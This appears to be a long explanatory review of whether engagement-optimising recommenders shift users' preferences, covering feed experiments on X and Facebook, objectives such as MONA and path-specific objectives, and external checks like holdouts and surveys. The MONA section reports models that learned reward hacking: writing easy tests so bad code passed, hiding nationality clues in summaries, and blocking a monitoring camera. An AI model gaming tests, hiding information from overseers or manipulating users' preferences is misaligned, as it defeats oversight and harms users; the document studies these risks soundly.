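Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube so they could control recommendations without YouTube's cooperation. They filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations.

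Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed it. Altogether, 8,883 people took part in four experiments, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of liberal videos they chose was 6 percentage points higher than with balanced recommendations, and among conservatives it was 12 points lower. Opinions barely moved. The experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons found no shift. One study found small shifts to the right, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative.

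The researchers also randomized the political side of the first video shown to moderates, which affected their opinions more than the recommendations did. The estimated effects were two or three times the smallest recommendation effect that the studies could reliably detect. So the moderates' opinions could change and the surveys could detect it, but a somewhat more slanted choice of later videos didn't change those opinions much further.

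In a fourth experiment, participants could not choose videos and watched a sequence that either kept the same intensity or became steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues again found no substantial polarisation. They stress that their experiments cannot show the effects of months or years of viewing, or the effects on small groups of unusually susceptible people.

### Turning on the algorithm on X

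The Meta experiments all changed the feeds of people who had already been using them, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied switches both to and from an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

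Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events. The average shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

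When people who had used the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one, their views did not move back significantly (a difference of 0.017 standard deviations).

Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible explanation in the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

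If this explanation is right, turning off an algorithm is a poor way to measure its past effects. Guess and colleagues' null result on Facebook and Instagram would then be compatible with a lasting effect from the years before the experiment.

The evidence for the effect is weaker than the overall sample suggests. It comes from the 1,206 participants who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default, and they may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond to an algorithm. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The shift also appeared mostly among Republicans and independents.

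Still, a recommendation that leads someone to follow an account can bring engagement for months, and only a long-horizon recommender is rewarded for that later engagement. If following the account also changes the person's opinions, the recommender has been rewarded for a recommendation that changed them. The experiment did not test whether the changed opinions themselves increased engagement.

Two other studies of X looked at individual posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, people reported how they felt after reading each post. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made them feel better about their own political side and worse about the other side than posts from a chronological feed did. The study does not establish whether these feelings last.

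In the other study, described in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), independent researchers moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down in people's feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this influenced affective polarisation, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had not.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
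|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed instead of the algorithm | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | Effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | No political advertisements | 6 weeks | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted instead of balanced recommendations | About 23 minutes | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
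| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Algorithm instead of a chronological feed | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Chronological feed instead of the algorithm | 7 weeks | No significant change |

### How much a null result rules out

A precise null result means that a particular change, made to particular people for a particular time, moved their average by less than the margin of error. The results from Facebook and the imitation of YouTube are therefore strong evidence against the idea that ordinary feeds quickly radicalise most of their users, but much weaker evidence about slow change.

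Suppose a feed moves people's attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the total shift is 0.03, about as small as most of the estimates from the like-minded-sources experiment. If the changes last, they add up to 0.6 after five years, a large shift. If instead a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.1. After three months the totals in these two cases would be 0.030 and 0.027, too close for an experiment of that size to distinguish. Nyhan and colleagues found that their results did not depend on how long people had been on Facebook, but they say their design can't capture effects that build up over years.

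*Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a University of St.Gallen summary of the X experiment, suggests that opinions on current issues shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. Finding no change in party loyalty after seven weeks is therefore weaker evidence against a long-term effect than finding no change in views on the war in Ukraine would have been.

Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If 1% of users moved by one standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues looked for such groups, and none of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant. But the most easily influenced people may not share any trait that a platform or survey records.

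These experiments also miss effects that reach everyone at once. A standard analysis assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's results. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that feed experiments violate this assumption, since people with chronological feeds still see posts the algorithm made popular when their friends reshare them. Algorithms also influence what people post. If a ranking formula rewards angry posts and politicians respond by writing more of them, both groups in the experiment see more angry posts from politicians, and the comparison shows no difference.

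Neither of the two tested feeds was designed to change people's attitudes, so the null result does not show what would happen if an algorithm searched for the posts that change people most. The experiment with hostile posts on X suggests that a targeted change to a feed can have an effect when a general one does not.

Finally, political attitudes are only a small part of what a recommender might change. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. A feed could turn someone from an occasional viewer of short comedy clips into a nightly one without affecting their politics, and none of the surveys behind these null results would have detected this. Such changes are probably more relevant to a recommender's reward than opinions about the minimum wage. Google's finding that people learn to ignore poor advertisements shows that exposure can change what they click on over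 a few months, though it doesn't show a recommender exploiting this.

### Could a recommender exploit effects this small?

A platform might be able to find a shift in its data that is too small for a survey to detect. A simple two-group experiment needs about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations. The experiment on like-minded sources had fewer than 12,000 in each group, while a large platform has hundreds of millions of users.

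But learning to cause the shift is harder than detecting it. The platform in this calculation compares two groups who have had different feeds throughout. A recommender has to work out which of thousands of recommendations caused the shift, and each contributes only a tiny part of an already small effect. Spotify's researchers had trouble even telling two recommendation policies apart by users' later listening.

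This makes elaborate plans, like the one the simulated news recommender learned in the user-tampering experiment, seem unlikely at present. A long-horizon system could more easily learn to favor items that tend to be followed by more use, whatever the reason. Some of those items might increase use by changing people, and the system could learn to favor them without representing that change. Better methods for assigning credit to individual recommendations would make both kinds of learning easier.

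### An experiment that would settle the question

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one does not vary the horizon, because a chronological feed optimises nothing and so has no γ. Switching between the two changes the mix of sources, the order of posts and the number of posts from strangers all at once. An algorithm with γ = 0 could produce the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. Their result supports the view that feeds can change people, which both sides of the dispute over horizons accept.

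By contrast, the live tests of SlateQ at YouTube and of podcast recommendations at Spotify varied the horizon but measured only how much people watched or listened. A decisive experiment would both vary the horizon and measure preferences.

It could work as follows:

1. The platform assigns users at random to recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, for example one response, one day and one month. Several horizons are better than two, because a shift that grew steadily with the horizon would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of one training run.
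2. Each recommender learns only from its own group's data. With shared data, the myopic recommender would be learning from people whom the long-horizon one had changed.
3. Users stay in their groups for at least a year. Where people influence one another, the platform assigns whole communities to the same group.
4. From time to time, everyone sees the same items, drawn at random from a fixed pool. The items must be new to all of them, since people skip a video they have already watched whatever their tastes.
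5. At the end, all groups get the same recommender for several weeks, as in Google's studies of advertising, to show which differences last.

The fourth step measures preference shift directly and largely avoids the problem of low participation in surveys. Iyer reports that in one of Meta's 2020 experiments, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. At that rate, a platform would have to invite about 12 million people per group to get 157,000 survey responses, whereas it could show the test items to everyone.

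Researchers would still need smaller surveys, because they can't tell from people's choices whether those people are glad of the change. They could ask a random sample of people at the start what they would like to see more and less of, then ask again at the end and show them how their viewing had changed. If someone now watches far more chess and is pleased about it, their preferences have shifted, but hardly in a harmful way.

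The size of the shifts would not be enough to tell the two explanations apart, so the researchers should also record, before the experiment, which tastes bring the platform the most reward. Planned influence would move people towards those tastes even if they had shown little interest in them, whereas feedback loops would move people in every group further towards whatever they already clicked on most. A longer horizon could also reduce some shifts, for instance if the recommender showed less clickbait, so the researchers would need to report the direction of each change as well as the total.

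Such an experiment raises an ethical problem because it would deliberately expose people to a system that might manipulate them. Nyhan and colleagues faced a similar concern, so they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and agreed in advance to stop before the election if measures of people's welfare changed much more than expected. A platform that already uses a long horizon could likewise shorten it for a random group of users. But the X experiment suggests that removing an influence may not undo its effects, so a null result among existing users would be hard to interpret. The platform could avoid this problem by also randomly assigning new users when they join, before either recommender can change them.

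## Training objectives meant to remove the incentive

A platform can change what its recommender maximises without waiting for such an experiment. Researchers have proposed several objectives that reduce a recommender's incentive to change its users. It is hard to reduce that incentive without also hiding the long-term harm that a longer horizon helps the system avoid.

### Shortening the horizon

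The simplest proposal, which Krueger and colleagues discuss, is to set the discount factor γ to 0, so that training gives the system no credit for changing users. This needs no model of anyone's preferences and no decision about which preferences are good. But selection among versions of the system can bring the incentive back, and the system no longer learns that clickbait drives people away.

The two earlier examples show when a moderate horizon offers a compromise. One was a choice between a good item and bait, and the other was a choice between topic A and topic B, which users like more each time they see it.

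| Discount factor γ | Good item or bait? | Topic A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.71 | Bait | A |
| 0.71 to 0.8 | Bait | B |
| Above 0.8 | Good item | B |

With these numbers, no value of γ avoids both bait and the incentive to change the user, and between 0.71 and 0.8 the recommender has both problems. In the slower version of the topic example, B has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.96, so any γ between 0.8 and 0.96 avoids both. A moderate horizon can therefore avoid both problems if bait drives people away faster than recommendations change their tastes. A platform would have to measure both rates, which probably differ across topics and users.

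*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes the same conflict more generally. With a longer horizon, a system can learn forms of influence that take more steps, and later gains have more time to make up for any reward lost at the start. But long-term harms, such as lost trust, also start to affect the total reward. The paper includes a proof for a simple setting in which a user can change once, permanently. If the changed user yields more reward per step on average, a system that maximises total reward has an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

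### Replacing the system's foresight with an overseer's

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the method introduced in *MONA*, keeps γ at 0 but adds an overseer's judgement about the future:

reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. In the bait example, an overseer who expected bait to drive people away could give it an approval of −0.2. Bait would then score 0.4, below the good item's 0.5, even though the recommender still looks only one step ahead. The overseer could also approve of topic B if it were chamber music and disapprove if it were conspiracy videos, a difference that click probabilities do not capture.

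The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, so observed return visits cannot serve as the approval. If the overseer waited to see which users came back and rewarded whatever had preceded their return, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning again. A model trained to predict return visits is also risky, because it could give B a high score for the later clicks regardless of what had made people like it.

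None of the experiments in *MONA* involved recommenders. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests so easy that bad code could pass. With the paper's method, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the summary. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to hide clues to the nationality in the wording. The new method prevented this, except when the approval came from having a fixed model finish the task and scoring its decision. In the third experiment, a grid game, the agent could block a camera and then score twice. It learned to do so under ordinary reinforcement learning with a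 long horizon, but not under the new method.

These results depend on the quality of the overseer's approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the grid game's perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never tampered with the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the low completion rate to too little optimisation.

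A recommender would need approval for millions of items shown to millions of people, so a platform would have to rely on written rules or a trained model for most approvals. The recommender could also exploit any mistaken approval in a single step, for example by learning to show a clickbait video that the overseer wrongly approved of. Training would not reward a good long-term strategy if the overseer failed to see its value. The method's developers advise against using it on today's systems, whose risks they consider limited, and recommend better monitoring first.

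### Ignoring reward that comes from changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets the system plan ahead but removes the reward it would get by changing people's preferences. The paper calls part of the environment *delicate* if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm, as with political beliefs. The rest is *robust*, and the system may plan to change it.

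When it calculates the reward, a path-specific objective cuts the path in Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram that runs from a recommendation through the user's later opinions to a later click. The calculation has three steps:

1. The designers choose a default, such as random recommendations, and predict how the user's preferences would develop under it.
2. For each possible recommendation, the system predicts later rewards as if the user had those default preferences.
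3. The system picks the recommendation with the highest predicted return.

The score of a recommendation a is therefore

E[return after a, with preferences set to Z(ā)]

where E means the expected value, ā is the default and Z(ā) is the preferences the user would have had under it. Since Z(ā) does not depend on a, the system cannot raise the score by changing the user's preferences.

Designers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a trusted default policy, by assuming a rule for how tastes usually drift, or by holding preferences at their present level. In the topic example, the last option fixes B's click probability at 0.3. The return is then 0.5/(1−γ) for A and 0.3/(1−γ) for B, so A has the higher return at every horizon. The platform gives up the extra clicks that B would eventually have brought. If B is chamber music that the user would have come to love, the user misses out on that enjoyment.

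Changing the default can change which topic the objective favours. If the platform simulates an even random mix of the two topics from the user's first visit, B's simulated click probability rises by 0.05 per step on average and passes A's at the sixth step. From then on, the objective favours B, even for a real user who has seen only A and still has little interest in B.

Unlike a short horizon, a path-specific objective can preserve the system's incentive to avoid clickbait. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' loyalty to the service as robust, assuming that it is fine to build loyalty by serving people well. The system therefore still loses later clicks, and the reward for them, when clickbait drives a user away. But loyalty is hard to separate from preferences. If people leave because clickbait has lowered their opinion of the service, and the designers treat that opinion as delicate,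 the objective excludes the loss and the system is again rewarded for showing clickbait.

### When another variable stands in for preferences

Designers cannot measure the reward for a path-specific objective over more than one step from experiments alone. A recommendation changes the user's history, which affects later clicks both directly and by changing the user's preferences. An experiment shows only the combined effect, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions to separate the two.

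*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this separation can fail. In its example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace. The player loses, overestimates the mace and buys one. To remove the incentive for this trick, the company makes the system predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the weapons.

But the player has also learned how to fight with a mace, and in the data this knowledge always rises with the player's opinion of the mace. The system can therefore attribute the purchase to the knowledge, in which case the trick still earns a high score when the opinion is held fixed.

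The same could happen with topic B, because a user's taste for B rises with the number of B videos in their history. If the model learns to predict the extra clicks from the history instead of the taste, it will predict a click probability of 0.8 after five videos even when the taste is held at its original level. Training cannot correct this mistake, because the data contain no users who watched five B videos without coming to like the topic more.

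One possible remedy is to train the model of original opinions on people who have seen only one post each. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that this severely limits the training data and may make the recommendations much worse.

### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective does not stop recommendations from changing people, even if it is calculated perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues tested theirs in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, where population-based training had sped up the drift in users' interests. They changed the score used to select networks to one based on default preferences. This slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The three ways of estimating the default worked about equally well. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more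 of it.

Users' interests still drifted under every method, and even under random recommendations, because the simulation builds in this drift. Accurate recommenders cause more drift because they show each person the same topics more often.

The objective therefore makes a recommender safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But a recommender could radicalise someone just by serving their current interests, if the content that interests them most is radicalising.

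The third view of horizons treats this accidental influence as the main problem. A path-specific objective addresses planned influence, so on that view it would leave much of the harm in place. Training with one would still help show which view is right, because any preference shifts that remained under a well-estimated version would be side effects.

### A preference model that goes stale

Several remedies for *reward tampering*, in which a system changes how its own reward is calculated, are special cases of path-specific objectives. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies do not transfer to recommenders. In a reward-tampering problem, the reward function has hidden settings with a correct value, and the system's actions can distort its estimate of them. A recommender's reward function has no such settings, since a click earns a reward of 1 whatever the user thinks. Users'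 opinions affect whether they click, but these opinions have no fixed correct value.

Three of the four remedies also assume that the hidden settings do not affect what the system observes next. For a recommender, this would mean that people's opinions did not affect their recorded clicks. The system then could not learn which recommendations work.

The fourth remedy could work in principle. The platform learns a model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the engagement the model predicts instead of the engagement the recommender actually gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model becomes outdated. Someone who develops an interest in politics independently of the feed would still see little about it, because the old model predicts they will not click.

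Updating the model solves this problem, but the model then reflects the recommender's influence on the user again. Suppose a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.5 and topic B with probability 0.3, and seeing B three times through exploration raises its probability to 0.6. A model frozen at the start still ranks A higher, although the user now prefers B. An updated model ranks B higher, but it would do the same if the interest had come from a friend. To treat the two cases differently, the platform would have to know how the user's tastes would have changed without the feed.

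### Which self should the system satisfy?

Even knowing exactly why someone's tastes changed would not settle which tastes should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist if he did. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. If a system adds up these scores and plans more than two steps ahead, it gains by converting Bob.

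The original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob wants it always to do so, so no policy is best for both. The scores would be the same if the influence were good for him, so the mathematics cannot show which Bob is right.

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in the preferences they use to score each step:

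| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people improve on their natural course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
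| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step at a time | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

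Reinforcement-learning recommenders implicitly use real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Path-specific objectives and the safe-shift penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation both fall under natural-shifts reward.

Another example shows why ignoring changes in preferences may not prevent them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he tried it. Without the system's influence, he keeps the ambition but does nothing about it. A system that scores every step by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, since his natural preferences also include the ambition. Pursuing what Derek originally wanted is enough to change his preferences, even if the system has no hidden plan to change them.

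ParetoUD tries to avoid choosing between selves. It allows a policy π only if every self that the person could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every θ

Here θ is one possible self and EU is the expected total score under that self's preferences. Among the policies that pass, the objective selects one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another.

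Topics A and B show how restrictive this can be. Suppose an even mix of the two counts as inaction, and each self rates a feed by the share of its items they would click on. The original user clicks on A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, so they rate the even mix 0.4. The changed user clicks on A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8, so they rate it 0.65. More B makes the feed worse for the original user, and more A makes it worse for the changed one. Only the even mix passes, so the recommender can't personalise the feed at all.

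*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that this much caution makes alignment trivial unless designers add a way to evaluate changes in preferences. It starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that users supply the missing judgement. They object that path-specific objectives and safe-shift penalties do not account for changes people welcome. One author, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them. A recommender with information about such *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about one's own preferences, could distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If it could predict how an item would change someone, it could also ask for consent before recommending it. Ashton and Franklin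 expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary tastes, but acknowledge that a recommender might act to change those too.

### Whether platforms use these objectives

The evidence for path-specific objectives and safe-shift penalties in recommendation comes from simulations. Both approaches require an explicit model of users' underlying preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that recommenders did not normally have one. A limited search of research papers from 2024 onwards found no platform that reported using either approach, or *MONA*'s overseer approval, in production. The search did not cover company websites or news reports, and a company could use such an objective without publishing it.

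One-step rewards like OneRec's are already in production. Companies have practical reasons for choosing them, so their use is not evidence that a company wanted to avoid influencing its users.

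## Checks outside the engagement objective

Unlike path-specific objectives, the following safeguards do not require a model of how people's tastes would have developed without the recommender. A platform can ask users what they think of its recommendations, keep some users on an older system for comparison, or let users change their own feeds, and governments can make such checks compulsory. Topic B from the earlier example is a hard test for all of these checks, because people click on it more as they see more of it. Since this change in taste raises engagement, a check can detect it only by measuring something else.

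### Turning survey answers into reward

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, added survey answers to the reward of a candidate generator. The researchers, who worked at Google, built on YouTube's REINFORCE recommender but did not name the commercial platform where they tested the new version.

The platform asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, items they had recently watched or read. Across more than two million rated interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings, so the surveys contained information that behaviour did not. But people answered only about 2% of the surveys, which left one rating for every few thousand interactions.

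The system therefore predicts the ratings that people did not give:

1. A second output of the recommender's network estimates the probability that the user would rate an item 4 or 5. It uses the user state, the item, its creator and the time the user spent on it.
2. Most ratings are high, so training gives extra weight to the low ones. Otherwise the model could do well by predicting that everyone likes everything. A later step corrects the predictions to match the real share of satisfied answers.
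3. The system multiplies the engagement reward by the predicted probability. If the probability is below 0.75, the reward is zero.

The threshold matters, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | Minutes watched | Predicted probability of satisfaction | Minutes × probability | Reward with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful video | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misleading video | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 | 0 |

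Without the threshold, the misleading video still receives a higher reward. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

A test lasting over a month compared the full system with the same recommender using an engagement-only reward. The full system received 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer one- and two-star ratings. Users also disliked 1.11% fewer items and dismissed 3.03% fewer, although the satisfaction model was not trained on either signal. A separate model estimated satisfaction for every interaction. By its estimates, satisfying engagement was 0.23% higher and unsatisfying engagement was 0.93% lower. The ratings and dismissals are more convincing evidence than these estimates because they came directly from users.

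Surveys have a bias of their own. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, also from Google, reports that people are more likely to answer when they are satisfied. If half of all users are satisfied, and 3% of them answer compared with 1% of the others, 75% of the answers will be favourable. The paper's correction estimates how likely each person was to respond and gives more weight to answers from those who were less likely to. It cannot recover the opinions of people who have already left the service.

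### When the changed user is satisfied

A satisfaction reward may still favour the shift towards topic B, depending on how people feel about B once they like it. Suppose users click on topic A with probability 0.5, and on B with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If they are satisfied with 90% of their clicks on either topic, both returns fall by 10%, so B still has the higher return when γ is above about 0.71, as it does when the reward is clicks.

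Suppose people are satisfied with 90% of their clicks on A but only half of those on B, perhaps because they watch B out of habit. Without the threshold, A yields 0.45 per step and B yields at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the recommender chooses A at every horizon.

A satisfaction reward can therefore reveal a growing habit that people do not value, but not a change in what they value. The system predicts satisfaction from the user's current state, so its predictions change as the user does. If a feed turned a user into a conspiracy theorist, that user might give every conspiracy video five stars.

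### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can also ask people which posts they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares such answers with Twitter's engagement-based ranking. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it.

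The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted tweets like the algorithm's only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of what people said they wanted, at least for political content.

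The researchers then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of about 20. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the reduction in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

Half of the 20 tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so the result might differ with a wider selection. People may welcome civil posts from opponents if the selection includes any. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but the researchers had to decide that hostility was undesirable.

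Ranking by stated preference reduces the influence of impulsive clicks. It does little to prevent a lasting change in someone's politics, because a person who had become more partisan after years of recommendations would ask for partisan posts and get them. The study surveyed people's preferences only once, so it cannot show how those preferences arose.

### Keeping some users on an older system

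Slow changes are easier to see with a *long-run holdout*. The platform randomly chooses a small group of users, such as 1%, and keeps their recommender unchanged for a year or more while everyone else receives each new version. The difference between the groups is the combined effect of all the updates.

This can reveal harm that separate A/B tests miss. Suppose a platform launches 20 changes in a year, and each lowers the share of people who are glad they use the service by 0.05 percentage points. If that share is around half, a test needs nearly 16 million survey answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting one such change. Detecting the combined fall of one percentage point with the same probability takes only about 39,000 answers per group. At a response rate of 2%, the platform would have to send surveys to about two million people in each group, which is feasible for a service with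 hundreds of millions of users.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky in which more varied feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The effects on people's own engagement were modest, and the researchers name the experiment's short length as a limitation.

Even a long holdout can miss the shift towards topic B. If the platform measures only clicks, it will count the extra clicks from users of the new recommender as a success. Using the holdout to decide what to launch could make matters worse, because a company that kept the version with the best retention after a year would also select for influence on users that is too slow to show up in an ordinary A/B test.

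To detect the shift itself, the platform would have to give both groups the test described earlier, which uses unfamiliar items. The comparison would still miss any influence that the old and new recommenders share. If both optimise for the next month's visits, both may move people towards B at the same rate. The holdout group would be more informative if it used a simpler system, such as one trained only on immediate responses, instead of last year's version of the same recommender.

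In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a report published in 2025, a group of researchers, technologists and policy specialists asks platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months continuously. It also asks them to publish the combined results and submit the experiments to an independent audit. Other proposals concern what platforms should disclose:

- the data and weights that their recommenders use
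- the metrics by which they measure long-term value to users
- the metrics by which they judge the teams that design recommenders.

A team's incentives could matter as much as the discount factor. A team that earns its bonus by raising usage this quarter has a reason to keep any version of the recommender that does so, even if the model is optimized only for the next click.

### Long-term value and retention

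The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* favours recommenders that optimise for "long-term user value", which it defines by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", or what they want on reflection. Kuaishou's system for bringing people back sooner has a different aim, although the same phrase could easily describe it.

Someone who opens an app every night and wishes they didn't counts as a success for retention but a failure for long-term value. The reverse may be true of someone who finds a good exercise routine, closes the app and goes running. *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret and loss of self-control as signs that a platform is failing its users, and suggests that outside surveys of regret could check whether platforms optimise for long-term preferences.

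Retention is some evidence of value. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, told Tech Policy Press that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. But he also said that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that companies use it for this reason. So good retention does not show that a platform has moved away from ranking by engagement.

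Surveys of regret would identify the people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who stay longer than they meant to. But a recommender can also change people's considered preferences, and these surveys would miss anyone who is glad to have changed. A platform could partly address this by asking people what they want from the service when they join and comparing their later use with those answers. It would still have to ask whether they welcomed any difference.

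### Resets, stated interests and feeds without profiling

User controls leave the judgement to the person concerned. They differ in what they change.

A reset makes the recommender disregard a person's history. This helps if the system has inferred someone's interests wrongly or keeps showing them an old interest, but it does not restore earlier tastes. In the earlier example of a narrowing feed, a user first clicks on 50% of football items and 40% of cooking items. Over ten weeks, the user's tastes shift towards what the feed shows, and those rates become 60% and 30%. If the user resets the feed to an even mix, football fills 67% of it after the next retraining, compared with 56% the first time.

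Stated interests are more promising because clicks don't have to change them. If someone asks in January not to see gambling videos and the platform respects the request, the recommender cannot gain by making gambling more attractive to them in June. *Better Feeds* would require platforms to offer and honour such settings. The protection lasts until the person changes the setting and covers only subjects they thought to mention.

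A feed without profiling chooses what to show without using a record of the person's behaviour. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one such option for each recommender. Such a feed cannot tailor new influence to the individual, but earlier influence can persist in the accounts people follow, as it did in the X experiment.

The evidence suggests that only a minority of people would use these controls. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). This is a stated intention, so the share who did so could be lower. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed, but they were volunteers on a single platform. Smaller controls also seem to get little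 use. Christakopoulou and colleagues report that most users neither like nor dismiss items, and according to the Twitter study, platforms rarely observe stated preferences through buttons such as "Do not recommend".

The people a recommender has changed most may be the least likely to switch it off, because the feed now suits them. This makes the default setting important. *Better Feeds* asks platforms to give minors, by default, a recommender that optimises for long-term value, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what is valuable to them. As general guidance, it recommends the long-term default for everyone.

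### What the law reaches

Three legal developments in 2026 bear on recommender design. The table gives their status in early December.

| Measure | Status | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU findings on TikTok | Preliminary, under a law already in force | The recommender's design, possibly including its objective |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict from March 2026 | Liability for harm, with no required training objective |
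| Australia's choice of default feed | Parliament passed the framework on 25 November, but the detailed rules are still to come | The interface and which accounts supply posts |

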